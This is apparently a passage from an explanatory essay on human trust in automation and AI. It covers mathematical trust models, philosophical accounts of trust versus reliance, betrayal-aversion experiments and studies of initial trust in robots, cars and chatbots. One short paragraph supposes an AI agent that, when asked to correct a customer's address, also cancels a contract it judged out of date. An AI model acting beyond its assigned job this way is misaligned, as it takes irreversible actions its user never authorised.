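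Guo and Yang tested the model with data from 39 people, who steered four simulated drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. The drones also tried to detect threats and were 70, 80 or 90% reliable. Participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's trust, Guo and Yang used the drones' results, what they had learned from the other 38 people, the person's own first ten reports, and then one report in every ten. Their predictions were typically off by 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1.

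That is quite accurate, although some of the accuracy comes from the regular reports. With one report every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085. The model also did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang sorted participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the drones' performance and then settled, "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low. Four people reported almost no trust throughout. One of the two measures used for the sorting was the model's prediction error, so people were classed as Bayesian decision makers partly because the model fitted them.

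### Other ways to model trust

Guo and Yang were not the first to write equations for trust in machines. In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray modelled the trust of people who ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give the equation as

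$$T_t = \phi_1 T_{t-1} + A_1(P_t + \phi_2 P_{t-1}) + A_2(F_t + \phi_3 F_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_t$$

Trust on one trial, $T_t$, depends on trust on the previous trial, the plant's performance $P$, whether a fault $F$ occurred, and random variation $\varepsilon_t$. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the data. Because the equation is linear, a fault on trial 50 lowers trust by as much as the same fault on trial 2, so the equation can't capture how trust becomes harder to change with experience. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues complain that it also doesn't explain why trust should be a weighted sum, and that it is hard to apply outside the plant where the data were collected.

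Guo and Yang's predictions were more accurate than those of this model, which had an error of 0.101, and those of OPTIMo, which had an error of 0.139. OPTIMo, a model by Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek, treats trust as a hidden quantity and infers it from the machine's performance and the person's behaviour. The comparison was a little unfair to OPTIMo because Guo and Yang removed behavioural evidence, such as a person's decisions to intervene, so that every model used the same data.

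Other models describe the choice between a machine and manual control. In one by Ji Gao and John Lee, a person's preference for the machine moves only part of the way towards its current advantage at each decision:

$$P_n = (1-s)P_{n-1} + s\,d + \varepsilon_n$$

Here $P$ is the person's preference, $d$ is the machine's average advantage over manual control and $s$ sets how fast the old preference fades. Suppose $s=0.2$ and $d$ has long been +10 but suddenly drops to −10. Ignoring random variation, the person still prefers the machine for the next three decisions and switches at the fourth. An observer might think she is stubborn or trusts the machine too much, when her preference is only slow to change.

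Bonnie Muir's models of trust from the 1990s are harder to interpret as a bet because they include, besides competence, the expectation that the other party will meet its responsibilities. This is closer to a moral expectation than to an estimate of probability. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that such components are difficult to measure.

### Is a calculated bet trust at all?

In *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993), the economist Oliver Williamson argues that talk of trust in such cases is "redundant at best and can be misleading". In Coleman's example, he says, Hambros lent the money because it knew the shipowner better than other banks did and had the best prospect of his future business. He thinks these facts fully explain the loan, so it adds nothing to say that the manager also trusted the shipowner. Williamson calls calculative trust "a contradiction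 in terms" because, in his view, people who really trust each other don't monitor, are inclined to forgive, and treat the relationship as a whole instead of weighing each transaction separately. He finds this kind of trust in personal relationships and not in commerce.

The clerk example gives his argument some support. At $p=0.98$ she stops checking because checking is more trouble than the errors it prevents. She doesn't count the sheets in a new pack of paper for the same reason, and nobody would say she has a trusting relationship with the paper.

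Cohen accepts that a bet isn't trust, but he argues that Williamson confused what trust is with why someone trusts. For Cohen, to trust someone is to rely on his commitment to do something, and a person can have calculated reasons for relying on a commitment. A firm that goes without a contract because its partner stands to profit from the deal is betting. If it goes without one because it relies on the partner's promise, it trusts, even if it chose to do so after working out the likely gains. This may explain how businesses can trust each other, but it helps less with trust in a car, because a car makes no promises.

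Reich-Graefe (2014), in *Calculative trust*, argues the opposite, that trust is inescapably calculative. Management researchers also still use the phrase "calculative trust". *Calculative Trust and Interfirm Contracts* uses it for trust that grows out of expected future gains to both parties.

For machines, a simpler reply seems sufficient. "Trust" can name one of the several inputs to Coleman's rule, the person's estimate of how likely the machine is to do what she needs. Two clerks with the same drafts to check and the same consequences for errors may behave differently because one thinks the assistant is right 99% of the time and the other thinks 90%. Researchers need a word for that difference. Williamson is right that such an estimate doesn't amount to the trust people have in their friends. But his personal trust, whose first ingredient is the absence of monitoring, would be a poor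 way to treat a satellite receiver. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* didn't monitor theirs and would have been better off if they had.

A middle position keeps the numbers but doesn't reduce trust to $p$. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023), in *How much do you trust me?*, measure trust by how little the trusting person plans to monitor, given the chance of success and what is at stake. The measure is meant for artificial agents as well as people. On their account, someone can want to avoid monitoring without believing that the other party is correspondingly trustworthy. A clerk who puts the assistant at 0.95 and doesn't check it is making a bad bet by the arithmetic above, and Loi and colleagues could describe her as trusting it more than another clerk who has the same estimate but checks. The measure has to allow for the time and effort of checking, as theirs does, because otherwise a clerk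 who skipped checks only because she was busy would seem to trust the assistant more than she does.

### Odds that nobody knows

The betting account works least well under uncertainty, when the chances are unknown. Before her first trip, the driver has no record of how the car performs. If she estimates 0.95, it isn't clear why the number should be 0.95 and not 0.90, or how it differs from a guess.

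Gambetta's probability is subjective, so the driver doesn't need to know the true chance of a safe trip. She doesn't need a precise figure either, because Coleman's rule depends only on whether her probability is above a threshold. If a crash would be ten times as bad as the trip is useful, she needs to believe that the odds of a safe trip are better than 10 to 1, and she may be sure of that without knowing whether they are 100 to 1 or 1,000 to 1. The Beta model also represents how uncertain she is. An estimate of 0.80 from the brochure might be $a=0.8$ and $b=0.2$, which a single bad trip would cut to 0.40, while the same estimate from a long record would hardly move.

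She can also choose where to make her first bets. In an empty car park, $L$ is small, so trying the system there is worthwhile even if $p$ is low, and what she learns helps with the next decision. The clerk can do the same by checking every draft at first. If she starts at $a=8$ and $b=2$, she needs 71 correct drafts in a row before her trust passes 0.975, the point at which she should stop checking. Other people's records can reduce this number. *TIP* (2023), a model of trust in teams with several people and several robots, borrows from online reputation systems, in which a buyer learns how trustworthy a seller is without having dealt with them.

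This reply works well for everyday failures but much less well for the overturned lorry. The Beta model treats every trip as a draw from the same pool of successes and failures, but a thousand uneventful trips in dry weather are good evidence only about similar trips, and very weak evidence about meeting a lorry that blocks two lanes. Hardin's point that people trust someone to do something in particular applies here, because the driver needs a separate record for each kind of situation and can have none for situations nobody has imagined. She can still assign those a probability, but defenders of suspension would say that the number merely hides the leap. A bettor could reply that she has allowed for surprises by lowering $p$ a little, although the theory doesn't specify by how much.

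Someone can also deliberately distort the inputs. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how recruiters for network marketing, in which members earn money by signing up others, tell stories that change how a recruit sees the gains and losses. For example, they present having to recruit one's own friends and family as a gain rather than a loss. The recruit's decision then satisfies Coleman's rule, given what he now believes. A car advertisement could change a driver's beliefs in the same way. So a decision can satisfy the rule and still be a mistake, and finding the mistake requires comparing the driver's $p$ with how often the car succeeds.

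The clerk can make that comparison only if she sees the results, which she does as long as she checks every draft. But above 0.975, by the arithmetic, she should stop checking. After that she learns only from errors that come back as complaints, each of which takes 600 minutes. If a quotation is too low and the customer accepts it, she will count the draft as a success.

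## Trust as a moral expectation, and whether machines can meet it

Suppose the clerk finds that her assistant has been pricing some quotations too low, and then learns that the firm that sells it had known about the fault for months and kept quiet. On the betting account, she has new evidence and should lower $p$. She will probably also be angry that the firm let her go on sending out wrong prices when it could have warned her. Philosophers who treat trust as a moral expectation start from this anger, which they think shows that she expected more of the firm than a good chance of correct drafts.

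### Betrayal and disappointment

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier complained that moral philosophers had written very little about trust, and she distinguished it from reliance. She argued that people we merely rely on can disappoint us, but people we trust can also betray us, or at least let us down. Her example is Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, because they were counting on his habits rather than his goodwill towards them.

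Her other main example is a local shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. People may have no choice but to keep buying there. They can rely on security guards to deter poisoners, and on the shopkeeper to protect his profits. They trust the shopkeeper only if they also count on him to want them unharmed. (Hardin's encapsulated interest is a looser standard, which the shopkeeper would meet if he wanted to keep their business.) Baier's first definition of trust is therefore "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of goodwill.

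Lee and See's definition of trust also includes vulnerability, but in their account the trusting person expects help with her goals, while in Baier's she expects goodwill. Baier also differs from Coleman, because she thinks people can trust without hoping to gain anything by it, and often without noticing that they are trusting until someone hurts them.

Baier also held that trusting someone usually means leaving something in their care and letting them judge how to look after it. The trusted person must also work out the limits of the job. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple is untrustworthy as a babysitter, even if he means well, because the parents left him in charge of only the child.

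Trust may not require goodwill. C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill's objection that a patient can trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting goodwill from her. Katherine Hawley's account avoids this problem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Hawley argued in 2014 that trust differs from reliance because the trusted person has a commitment, whatever his motives. If a colleague always brings too much lunch because he misjudges quantities, you might come to rely on his leftovers. If he eats everything himself one day, you go hungry but have no complaint against him, since he never committed to feeding you.

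Hawley's account also covers distrust. It would be odd to distrust the colleague about lunch, because he has no commitment to break. But the account needs a broad idea of commitment. Baier notes that people alone in library stacks trust strangers there to be looking for books and not for victims, though no stranger has promised them anything. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* presents further arguments against Hawley's account and suggests a revision.

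Richard Holton defined trusting someone as relying on them while being ready to feel betrayed if they fail. He called this taking a "participant stance", an idea he drew from P. F. Strawson, who contrasted treating people as responsible partners, toward whom we can feel resentment and gratitude, with treating them as objects to predict and manage. But people who trust tend to put the possibility of failure out of mind, so feeling betrayed may be a usual result of broken trust rather than part of trust itself.

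The three versions lead to the same conclusion about the clerk. The firm had a commitment to tell her about known faults, she was counting on it to care whether she sent out wrong prices, and she is right to resent its silence. All three also imply that the fault in the software gives her no grounds for resentment if nobody knew about it.

### The argument that people can only rely on machines

In its 2019 guidelines for "trustworthy AI", the European Commission's expert group on AI asked for both the technology and its makers to be trustworthy. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) replied that nobody can trust the technology.

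1. Someone who trusts a system to do a task has confidence that it will do it, believes it competent, and is vulnerable if it fails.
2. All of this is equally true of someone who merely relies on the system. Trust adds the possibility of betrayal, and a belief that the other party will act out of goodwill or because it has a commitment to honour.
3. To act out of goodwill, a party must be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. That takes feeling, and an AI system can at most imitate feelings.
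4. To have a commitment, a party must understand what someone expects of it, be free to do otherwise, and be a fit subject of blame if it fails. Blame for an AI system's failures belongs to the people who build and use it.
5. So an AI system can disappoint people but can't betray them, and they can rely on it but not trust it.

Step 2 excludes the betting account, which Ryan calls the rational account of trust. Citing Nickel and colleagues, he notes that this account treats trust as a prediction made without regard to motive. Ryan thinks this leads to absurd results, and he gives an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict that he will go on treating them well, so on the betting account they trust him, but Ryan thinks they plainly don't.

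The example of an employer who treats women well only because of sanctions is weaker than it looks. Someone who treats trust as a bet would also care about his motive, because his good behaviour will end when the sanctions do. If the sanctions were certain to last, the women would still have a complaint against him that no estimate of probability captures. But that complaint depends on his having a bad motive behind a good record. A lane-keeping system has no motive, so we can learn less from the case about machines than about people.

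Steps 3 and 4 seem right for a lane-keeping system or a satellite receiver. Ryan finds support in a story by the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines that his robot chauffeur refuses to drive through a red light when his wife needs to get to hospital. Tavani feels let down, but he admits that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its program left it no freedom to do anything else.

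The conclusion is ambiguous, though. Ryan says that people who claim to trust AI have "misplaced trust", the kind people give to a swindler. But if they can misplace their trust in a machine, they do trust it, and the machine lacks whatever would make that trust fitting. So the argument at most supports the claim that trusting a machine, in the moral sense, is always a mistake, not that people never do it.

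Ryan's practical worry still holds. If a software fault causes a self-driving car to crash, he says, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to disclaim responsibility because the car made its own decisions. Calling the car trustworthy makes that excuse a little easier. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who sat on the Commission's expert group, was harsher. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025), he called trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense and accused companies of using the guidelines for "ethics washing", or using talk of ethics as a cover.

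### Trusting the people behind the machine

One reply to Ryan is that people who say they trust a machine are really trusting its makers and operators. Ryan allows this, giving the example of the auction site eBay, whose users rely on its software to process payments and trust the company, or the people in it, to deal with swindlers. As Nguyen describes it, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg similarly holds that the betrayal a person feels when her phone fails is aimed at the manufacturer.

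This fits the clerk's case well. She relies on the assistant to get the prices right, and she trusts the firm to tell her when it knows they are wrong. The firm can betray her by hiding a fault, even if the assistant's drafts are better than her own. If the assistant loses her a customer, the firm is not necessarily to blame.

It's less clear that everything people call trust in a machine can be treated as trust in its maker. Nguyen gives the example of climbers deciding whether to trust an old rope. The manufacturer may have been honest and careful, but the climbers need to know whether this particular rope is still sound after years of falls. He adds that many machine-learning systems are now beyond what their makers can understand or control, so a maker's good intentions may be a poor guide to what such a system will do.

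A company is also an odd thing to trust, if trust needs feeling. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, discusses Hawley's scepticism about trust in groups, which came mainly from her view that the distinction between trust and reliance doesn't apply to them. Ryan notes that philosophers disagree about whether trusting an organisation means trusting the organisation itself or trusting its members in some complicated way.

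Whether a company itself can betray someone, or only the people in it can, matters for the argument about machines. Baltes and colleagues summarise a common objection: current AI isn't conscious, so it makes no sense to say it betrays anyone. But a company isn't conscious either, and people do speak of companies betraying them. If a company can have a commitment of its own, separate from those of its staff, then commitments don't require consciousness. A better explanation of why a company can have one and a lane-keeping system can't is that people can hold the company to its word, by suing it or making it pay. But if only the individuals in a company can betray, the clerk has to work out who knew about the fault and had a duty to tell her.

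### Trust as not asking

Nguyen replies to Baier that people can trust objects themselves, in a sense that does not involve goodwill or promises. He defines trusting something to do a job as not questioning whether it will, which means being disposed both to accept immediately that it will and to deflect questions about it. Strong enough reasons can overcome this attitude, but they must be stronger than those that would have changed one's mind while still deciding.

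A novice climber may fully believe that modern ropes don't break in normal use. But if she is halfway up a wall, relying on the rope with her life, and still can't stop worrying about it, she doesn't yet trust it in Nguyen's sense. Climbing instructors get rid of this worry by having novices jump off repeatedly from a little above their last anchor. Nguyen describes losing this kind of trust himself. After another driver swerved across a country road and hit him head-on, his opinion of the average driver stayed the same, and he depended on other drivers just as much, but he could no longer drive without suspicion.

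Lee and See's definition of trust does not distinguish believing that something is reliable from feeling at ease relying on it, but these cases show that the two can occur separately. The novice believes the rope will hold her but does not feel the ease that usually comes with that belief. A researcher would record high trust by asking her only whether the rope was reliable, but low trust by counting how often she tugged at the knot.

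Nguyen argues that betrayal by an object is something like betrayal by one's own memory or hands. Once we stop questioning a thing, he says, it becomes part of how we think and act, so its failure feels like a failure of part of ourselves. He cites a survivor of a California earthquake who wrote that being betrayed by the ground felt like "the ultimate treachery". Nguyen doesn't think this talk of betrayal is a metaphor, but he adds that even a metaphor would need explaining, since people choose this one when the ground moves.

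Nguyen's account is compatible with the betting account because he separates what trust is from the reasons someone comes to trust. The clerk can decide by arithmetic that drafts no longer need checking, and then stop wondering about them. Nguyen calls this later state trust. It is close to what Luhmann called confidence and has the same danger, because someone who dismisses small doubts would also dismiss the kind of small sign that the officers of the *Royal Majesty* missed.

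Nguyen's reply answers Ryan only in part. He gives good reason to think that a climber's attitude to her rope goes beyond reliance, but he doesn't show that the rope owes her anything, which is the part of the moral account that Ryan cares about. Nguyen says he isn't trying to show that objects are open to moral criticism, and he presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside the trust people place in each other.

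### Machines that seem like someone

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, starts from how a machine appears to the person using it. As Ryan reports his view, people can have "virtual trust" or "quasi trust" in robots and other artefacts even if these fail the strict tests for trust, because people meet them as quasi-others, things that seem to be someone. Whether the machine could deserve trust matters less than whether the person sees it as a partner. Ryan answers that this is misplaced trust again, and that it deceives people about what AI can do. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Coeckelbergh describes a relationship that people do form, while Ryan objects to their forming it.

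Coeckelbergh's description applies to far more people with chatbots than it did with robots. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, cite research in which users attributed motives and intentions to large language models. They conclude that people come to trust such systems more the way they come to trust other people than the way they come to trust tools.

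Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and a chatbot that drafts letters, writes code and gives advice doesn't fit that label well. But his reasons, that AI systems feel nothing and can't take the blame, don't depend on how many tasks a system can do. It is more useful to test a language model against each requirement of the moral account than to ask whether it counts as narrow AI.

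An agent, a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out its own steps, can exceed the limits of its job. If a clerk asks it to correct a customer's address, for example, it might also cancel a contract that looked out of date. This is very close to Baier's example of a babysitter who paints the nursery purple. Baier says the babysitter's goodwill makes no difference to that failure, so a machine can be untrustworthy in this way without having any will, good or bad. A thermostat can't fail in this way, because nobody leaves it anything to judge.

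The requirement of being moved by someone's dependence is harder for a machine to meet. Nguyen quotes Karen Jones's definition, on which a trustworthy person treats the fact that others are counting on her to do something as a reason to do it. If the clerk tells a chatbot that she will send its answer to a customer unchecked, it may well reply more cautiously, in which case her dependence has changed what it does. Ryan would say this isn't enough, because nothing matters to a system that feels nothing. Someone who thinks a reason is whatever steadily guides conduct in the right direction would say it might be enough. This disagreement is about minds, and agreeing on how to use the word "trust" wouldn't settle it.

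A chatbot can produce the sentence "I'll refund you by Friday" and an apology on Saturday, but it has nothing to lose by breaking its word and no way to make up for it. If a shop's chatbot promises a refund, the customer will demand the money from the shop. For now, the promise binds whoever deployed the chatbot.

### What people will pay to avoid betrayal

If betrayal is worse than ordinary loss, people should want better odds before depending on a person than before depending on chance. In *Trust, risk and betrayal* (2004), Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser tested this with 145 students in the Boston area. Each decision maker could keep \$10 for certain or take a gamble that paid either \$15 or \$8. By Coleman's rule, someone who cared only about the average payment should gamble when the chance of getting \$15 is above 2/7 (about 0.29).

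Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) describe the trust game as handing \$10 to a stranger, who receives \$30 and chooses how to split it. The stranger could give back \$15 and keep \$15, or give back \$8 and keep \$22. In another version, a lottery decided the result, but a second person's earnings still depended on it. In a third, a lottery decided the result and nobody else was involved.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each decision maker for the lowest chance of getting the \$15 at which he would gamble. They had already fixed the real chance or, in the trust game, calculated it from the share of second players who chose the even split. If the real chance was at least as high as the one he named, the gamble went ahead; otherwise, he got \$10. He therefore had nothing to gain by misstating his minimum.

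| What decides the result | Does a second person have money at stake? | Decision makers | Mean lowest chance accepted | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | No | 25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Lottery | Yes | 29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| The second person | Yes | 31 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

People wanted much better odds to trust a stranger than to enter a lottery with the same payments. Bohnet and Zeckhauser call this betrayal aversion. Someone who values each dollar equally and requires a 0.54 chance that the stranger will honor his trust behaves as though the \$8 he gets when betrayed were worth only about \$4.10. He treats the betrayal itself as a loss of nearly \$4, on top of the \$2 he loses in cash.

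Only 9 of the 31 second players chose the even split. This low rate doesn't explain the result, because the decision makers were naming the odds they would want, not guessing the odds they had. But there are possible explanations other than betrayal aversion. Decision makers may have disliked handing control to another person, making the effort to judge her, or owing their gains to her kindness. Bohnet and Zeckhauser reply that employers in other experiments pay to punish workers who shirk, which they say fits betrayal aversion but not the alternatives. This shows that people resent bad treatment, but not how much of the gap between 0.32 and 0.54 comes from resentment. A later study by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, *Betrayal Aversion*, found the same general pattern across Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, so it isn't peculiar to Boston students.

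If people regard a machine as a kind of lottery, they should accept lower odds of success from it than from a person. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas found some evidence for this when they asked 55 psychology and nursing students at a Colombian university whom they would consult in each of 30 situations. The students chose an adult 35% of the time and an AI system such as ChatGPT 28% of the time, and those who reported less trust in priests, peers and adults chose AI more often. Perhaps these less trusting students turned to AI because it couldn't betray them. But nobody in the study risked anything by their choices. The students as a whole also preferred AI for factual questions and people for social and moral ones, which may only reflect what they thought each was good at.

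### What would settle the dispute

A closer test would replace the second player in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game with a computer program. If people accepted odds of about 0.32, they would be treating the program as a lottery, as Ryan thinks they should. If they demanded 0.54, either the original effect was about losing control or people do fear betrayal by machines. Researchers could then tell players that the program's author keeps the extra money whenever it picks the \$8. If the odds people demand rise only at that point, Goldberg is right about where their feelings are aimed. Making the same program conversational without changing how it chooses would test Coeckelbergh's claim about quasi-others.

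Such an experiment would show how people react, but not whether their reaction is fair. People get angry at printers, but whether anyone is entitled to resent a machine depends on whether the machine can understand an obligation and answer for breaking it. Current systems can't answer for breaking an obligation, even if it is debatable whether they can understand one.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "trust" means. Ryan reserves the word for relationships that allow betrayal, while Lee and See's definition has no such condition. Both usages are legitimate, and under Lee and See's definition the driver can trust her car without thinking that it wishes her well. Confusion starts when someone uses the word in one sense and draws conclusions that depend on the other, for example by measuring how accurate people think a chatbot is and then concluding that they have a relationship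 of trust with it.

When the clerk says that she trusts her assistant, she may mean that she expects its drafts to be right, that she has stopped wondering about them, or that she believes the firm that supplies it would warn her of a fault. Better software would make the drafts more accurate, and an occasional spot check would keep her from relying on them without thinking. If she is wrong about the firm, neither will help, and she needs a new supplier or a law that makes firms disclose the faults they know about.

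## How trust forms before first contact

In the betting model, the clerk starts at $a=8$ and $b=2$ before she has seen any drafts, and a theory of trust has to explain where those numbers come from. By the time she opens a new assistant, she has usually heard something about it, used something like it and formed a general view of machines. The effect of these on her trust depends on how high she starts and how soon results outweigh her starting values. If successes and failures each have a weight of 1, a starting sum of $a+b=10$ still accounts for half the weight behind her trust after ten drafts and a tenth after ninety.

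### Layers and stages

In 2015, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed the experiments on trust in automation and sorted trust into three layers. Dispositional trust, their name for propensity to trust, varies with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust varies with the setting and the person's current state, such as how busy they are. Learned trust is trust in a particular system and has an initial and a dynamic part.

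Johannes Kraus, a psychologist at Ulm University, extended this scheme in his dissertation, *Psychological processes in the formation and calibration of trust in automation* (2020). His Three Stages of Trust are propensity to trust, initial learned trust and dynamic learned trust. According to *More Than a Feeling* (Miller, Kraus and colleagues, 2021), propensity comes partly from a person's character and background and partly from their history with technology. It influences how they evaluate a new system, which shapes their initial trust, and they then adjust that trust during use.

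On this view, a person's propensity to trust comes partly from experience. A driver whose first navigation device sent her down a farm track may be warier of the next gadget. The clerk who learned that her supplier had hidden a fault may at first trust every later assistant less, including one from an honest firm.

### What people have to go on

People can't observe trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from trust cues. Kraus distinguishes five kinds.

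| Kind of cue | What it concerns | What the driver might have before her first trip |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | What others think of the system or its maker | The brand, a neighbour's stories |
| Purpose | What the system is for and what its makers intend | The maker's claim that it designed the system to prevent crashes |
| Process | How the system works | The manual's pages on cameras and radar |
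| Performance | How well the system does its job | Published figures on how often it hands back control |
| Appearance | How the system looks and sounds | A tidy display and a calm voice |

Before a driver's first trip, nearly all her cues about whether to trust the car are second-hand. Once she is driving, she can see for herself how it performs. Miller and colleagues suggest that the weight people give to each kind of cue therefore changes over time, but they add that researchers have hardly studied this. Appearance is also easy to fake, since a bad car can have a calm voice, or a brochure that calls it "safe", as easily as a good one.

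People often trust strangers on the basis of these cues, even though the cues seem like weak evidence. D. Harrison McKnight, Larry Cummings and Norman Chervany tried to explain this in *Initial Trust Formation in New Organizational Relationships* (1998). Many theories held that trust grows slowly with experience, which implies that new colleagues should trust each other little at first, but several studies had found that they trusted each other a lot.

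McKnight and his colleagues gave three reasons why people trust someone they don't yet know. Some people are disposed to trust others in general. Institutions also help, because contracts, regulations and guarantees protect people, and a setting that looks normal suggests that things are in order. Finally, people take mental shortcuts. They judge a newcomer by a category, such as a respected profession, or take a small success in influencing the newcomer as a sign that they control the situation.

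The theory was about people at work, but most of it also applies to the driver. A regulator has approved her car, an insurer will cover it, and the steering wheel is in its usual place. Pressing the button once in a car park may persuade her that she knows how to handle the system. McKnight and his colleagues also thought that high initial trust could be fragile when it rests mainly on assumptions. The driver's estimate is fragile in this way, since it comes from a brochure and a single bad trip would halve it.

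### Meeting a robot for the first time

Miller and colleagues tested Kraus's stages by inviting people to meet TIAGo, a household robot with a head, an arm and a wheeled base. None of them had ever dealt with a humanoid service robot. After an unboxing and a short demonstration, they filled in questionnaires with scales from 1 to 7. Four items measured propensity to trust, for example "I usually trust automated technology until there is a reason not to." Seven measured trust in TIAGo, and another set measured how anxious participants felt at that moment.

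An operator then steered the robot by remote control towards each person twice from 3.7 metres away, and the person said "stop" when they started to feel uncomfortable. Participants' average trust rating rose from 5.10 before the first approach to 5.34 after it and 5.54 after the second. The average distance at which people stopped the robot fell from 35 to 19 centimetres.

Miller and colleagues analysed 28 people, with an average age of 30, and reported these correlations with trust:

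| Measured before the first approach | Trust before | Trust after one approach | Trust after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust automation | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Anxiety | −0.59 | −0.36 | −0.31 |
| Negative attitude to robots | −0.47 | −0.58 | −0.57 |
| Finding this robot uncanny | −0.63 | −0.62 | −0.62 |

The first two rows fit the idea that general tendencies and feelings matter most at the start, when people know little else. The third row doesn't, because people's opinion of robots in general was at least as closely related to their trust after two approaches as before the first, perhaps because they learned little that could change it from watching a robot drive up and stop.

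With so few people, though, these estimates are rough. For the estimate of 0.42, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.06 and 0.69, and for the estimate of 0.20, it could be slightly negative or above 0.5.

Miller and colleagues also concluded that propensity to trust automation affects initial trust through anxiety. People who generally trust automation felt calmer, calmer people trusted the robot more, and once the analysis included anxiety, propensity had no clear effect of its own. This is plausible, but participants answered all these questions in one sitting. Someone who already distrusts the robot may feel anxious for that reason, which would produce the same correlations.

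Propensity and negative attitudes together accounted for about 30% of the differences in initial trust. Everyone had met the same robot and seen the same demonstration, yet their trust still varied a great deal, which bears on Möllering's idea of suspension. Anxiety explains part of the remaining 70%, and part is error, because short questionnaires measure attitudes imprecisely. Suspension may also contribute, but the experiment can't separate its effect from the others.

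Participants had chosen to come and meet a robot, so very fearful people probably stayed away. Miller and colleagues also excluded two participants as outliers because they stopped the robot more than a metre away on its second approach. These may have been the two wariest people in the study, and excluding them may help explain why distance had no clear relation to trust.

### Brands, figures and motives

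Reputation is the cue people are most likely to have before they see a machine. Cui, Tu and Itoh (2023), in *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust*, asked 206 Japanese drivers to rate their trust in each of nine car brands and then their trust in a fully automated car from that brand, one that drives on any road without supervision. Nobody could buy such a car, so the drivers had to imagine that the brand sold one.

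Trust in the brand predicted trust in the imagined car with a standardised coefficient of 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The most trusted brand scored 4.75 out of 7 and its car 3.91, while the least trusted brand scored 3.15 and its car 3.08. The gap between the two cars was therefore about half the gap between the brands.

The coefficient probably overstates the effect of a brand. Each driver rated nine brands in a row, scoring each brand and then its car within minutes. Some people give high marks to everything, and rating so many in a row also encourages them to compare brands. In an earlier experiment by Yannick Forster and colleagues, which Cui and colleagues cite, information about a system's reliability changed people's trust but the brand's reputation did not.

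Whether such information works may also depend on the reader. In Kraus, Forster and colleagues' *Two Routes to Trust Calibration*, 519 people read about an automated driving system with high or low reliability, from a brand with a below-average, average or above-average reputation. According to Miller and colleagues, participants used the information differently depending on how much they enjoyed effortful thinking. Psychologists who study persuasion would expect this, because they distinguish people who work through the content of a message from people who go by surface features, such as who sent it.

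In a second survey, Cui and colleagues asked 103 other drivers to write down the first five words that came to mind for each of five brands. Drivers wrote more words about the more trusted brands, with one exception. They wrote 132 words about a famous Japanese brand that earned only medium trust, more than they wrote about one of the two most trusted brands. About a quarter of those 132 words concerned recent unethical events. This fits the moral account, because a scandal shows how a firm treats its obligations and not only how often its cars break down. But a bettor could also take a scandal as evidence about quality.

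A supplier can also tell people what a machine is supposedly trying to do. Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) told three groups of people who were about to talk to a mental health chatbot that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives, respectively (*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*). In one version of the experiment, with 160 people, all three groups talked to GPT-3, an early large language model. In another, with 150 people, they all talked to ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules, mostly turning what people type back into questions.

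After the conversation, participants rated how trustworthy the chatbot was on a scale from 1 to 7:

| What people heard beforehand | GPT-3 | ELIZA |
|---|---|---|
| It has caring motives | 5.13 | 1.83 |
| It has no motives | 4.59 | 1.88 |
| It has manipulative motives | 3.81 | 2.02 |

For GPT-3, one sentence about motives changed average trust by 1.3 points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For ELIZA, the differences were no larger than chance would produce. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) compared the result to a placebo, but the comparison is imperfect. A placebo works even though the pill contains no active ingredient, whereas praise did not measurably raise trust in ELIZA, which had very little to offer. What people are told beforehand seems to matter most when a system is capable and ambiguous enough for them to interpret its behaviour in more than one way.

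*Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, an MIT News article by Zewe, reports that most people who were told the chatbot was caring believed it. The differences were larger when Pataranutaporn and colleagues grouped people by the motive they saw in GPT-3 after the conversation. Trust was 5.17 among those who thought it caring and 2.38 among those who thought it manipulative. This comparison is weaker evidence, because someone who got bad advice may have decided for that reason that the chatbot was manipulative.

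When people thought GPT-3 was manipulative, their messages and its replies also became slightly more negative as the conversation went on. A language model's reply depends on what the user writes, so a suspicious user may get colder replies and find her suspicion confirmed. A lane-keeping system doesn't respond to its driver's opinion like this. In the Beta model, the clerk's starting values affect only how she counts the results, but a chatbot user's initial expectations can also affect the results themselves.

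### Expecting a machine not to err

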